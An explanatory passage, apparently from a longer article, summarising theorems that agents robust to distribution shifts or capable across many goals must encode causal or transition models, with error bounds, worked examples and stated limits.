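- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe, and also when some of its observations are missing.
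- The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.
- The reward rule stays the same, and whoever recovers the model knows this rule and the list of variables.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of special cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt's paper explains that its theorem also covers agents that succeed at this, because an agent that copes without being told about a change could also cope after being told, by ignoring the message.

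The post's other objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An experimenter can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model or consults one when it acts. Cross's result about lookup tables does concern internal structure, but it guarantees only two loops.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent observes them fully. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps to achieve, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose the agent's probability of success is always at least 1 − f times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

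√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − f))).

The proof again relies on the agent's choices. Suppose an agent will push a door 100 times and can aim for it to open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If, as k increases, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about k = 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes.

With f = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Under the theorem, a capable agent could therefore know almost nothing about a rare event, even though a failure rate of 1% halved the machine's return in fast mode. Reducing the limit for the 0.01 transition to 0.0015 would require goals with about 10,000 steps.

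The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy can't be used to bound any individual transition probability. We may be able to tell from such a policy which of two actions is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state or choose actions at random, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

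An agent with only one goal needs to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions, about which an observer initially knows nothing. They prove that learning the best policy for any one non-constant reward function gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. The result follows because there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be best.

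With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The result assumes that the policy is optimal, deterministic and memoryless. It also assumes that all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, or at least that relabelling the actions makes no difference.

### Agents that meet only a few kinds of shift

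Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs less knowledge to reach new goals than to adapt to new environments. Transition probabilities can be enough for planning, but when a lamp and a motor change in the same time step, they don't show which one affects the other. The agent needs to know this only if someone may intervene on one of them.

Few real agents face anything close to all mixtures of interventions on every variable. Suppose the agent in the motor example meets only two mixtures, with q = 0.5 and q = 0.7, and makes the best decision in each, stopping the motor in the first and running it in the second. From these decisions we can infer only that p is between 0 and 0.29. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. The two unseen kinds of task in ALFWorld are far too few for the theorem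 to apply, so success on them doesn't establish that an agent has a causal model.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If the training data fit two causal models that require different decisions after some intervention, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret in both cases, even with more data of the same kind. Domain randomisation can help because changing a simulator's friction or lighting is itself an intervention. However, the agent then learns the causal structure of the simulator, which may differ from that of the real environment.

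Supplying the causal graph directly doesn't always help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned models with and without the correct graph. When both observed the full state and trained on matched data, the graph made no direct difference to their errors outside the training distribution. The graph helped when the models observed only part of the state.

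Some agents keep their reward without knowing much about their environment. A robot that follows the left-wall rule through a maze without loops doesn't need a map. A policy of always running a machine carefully contains no information about how often fast mode fails. The theorems don't cover this policy because they require low regret, and its regret is 20 when fast mode never fails. An agent would have to know which machines are sound to earn 100 from them and 80 from the fragile ones.
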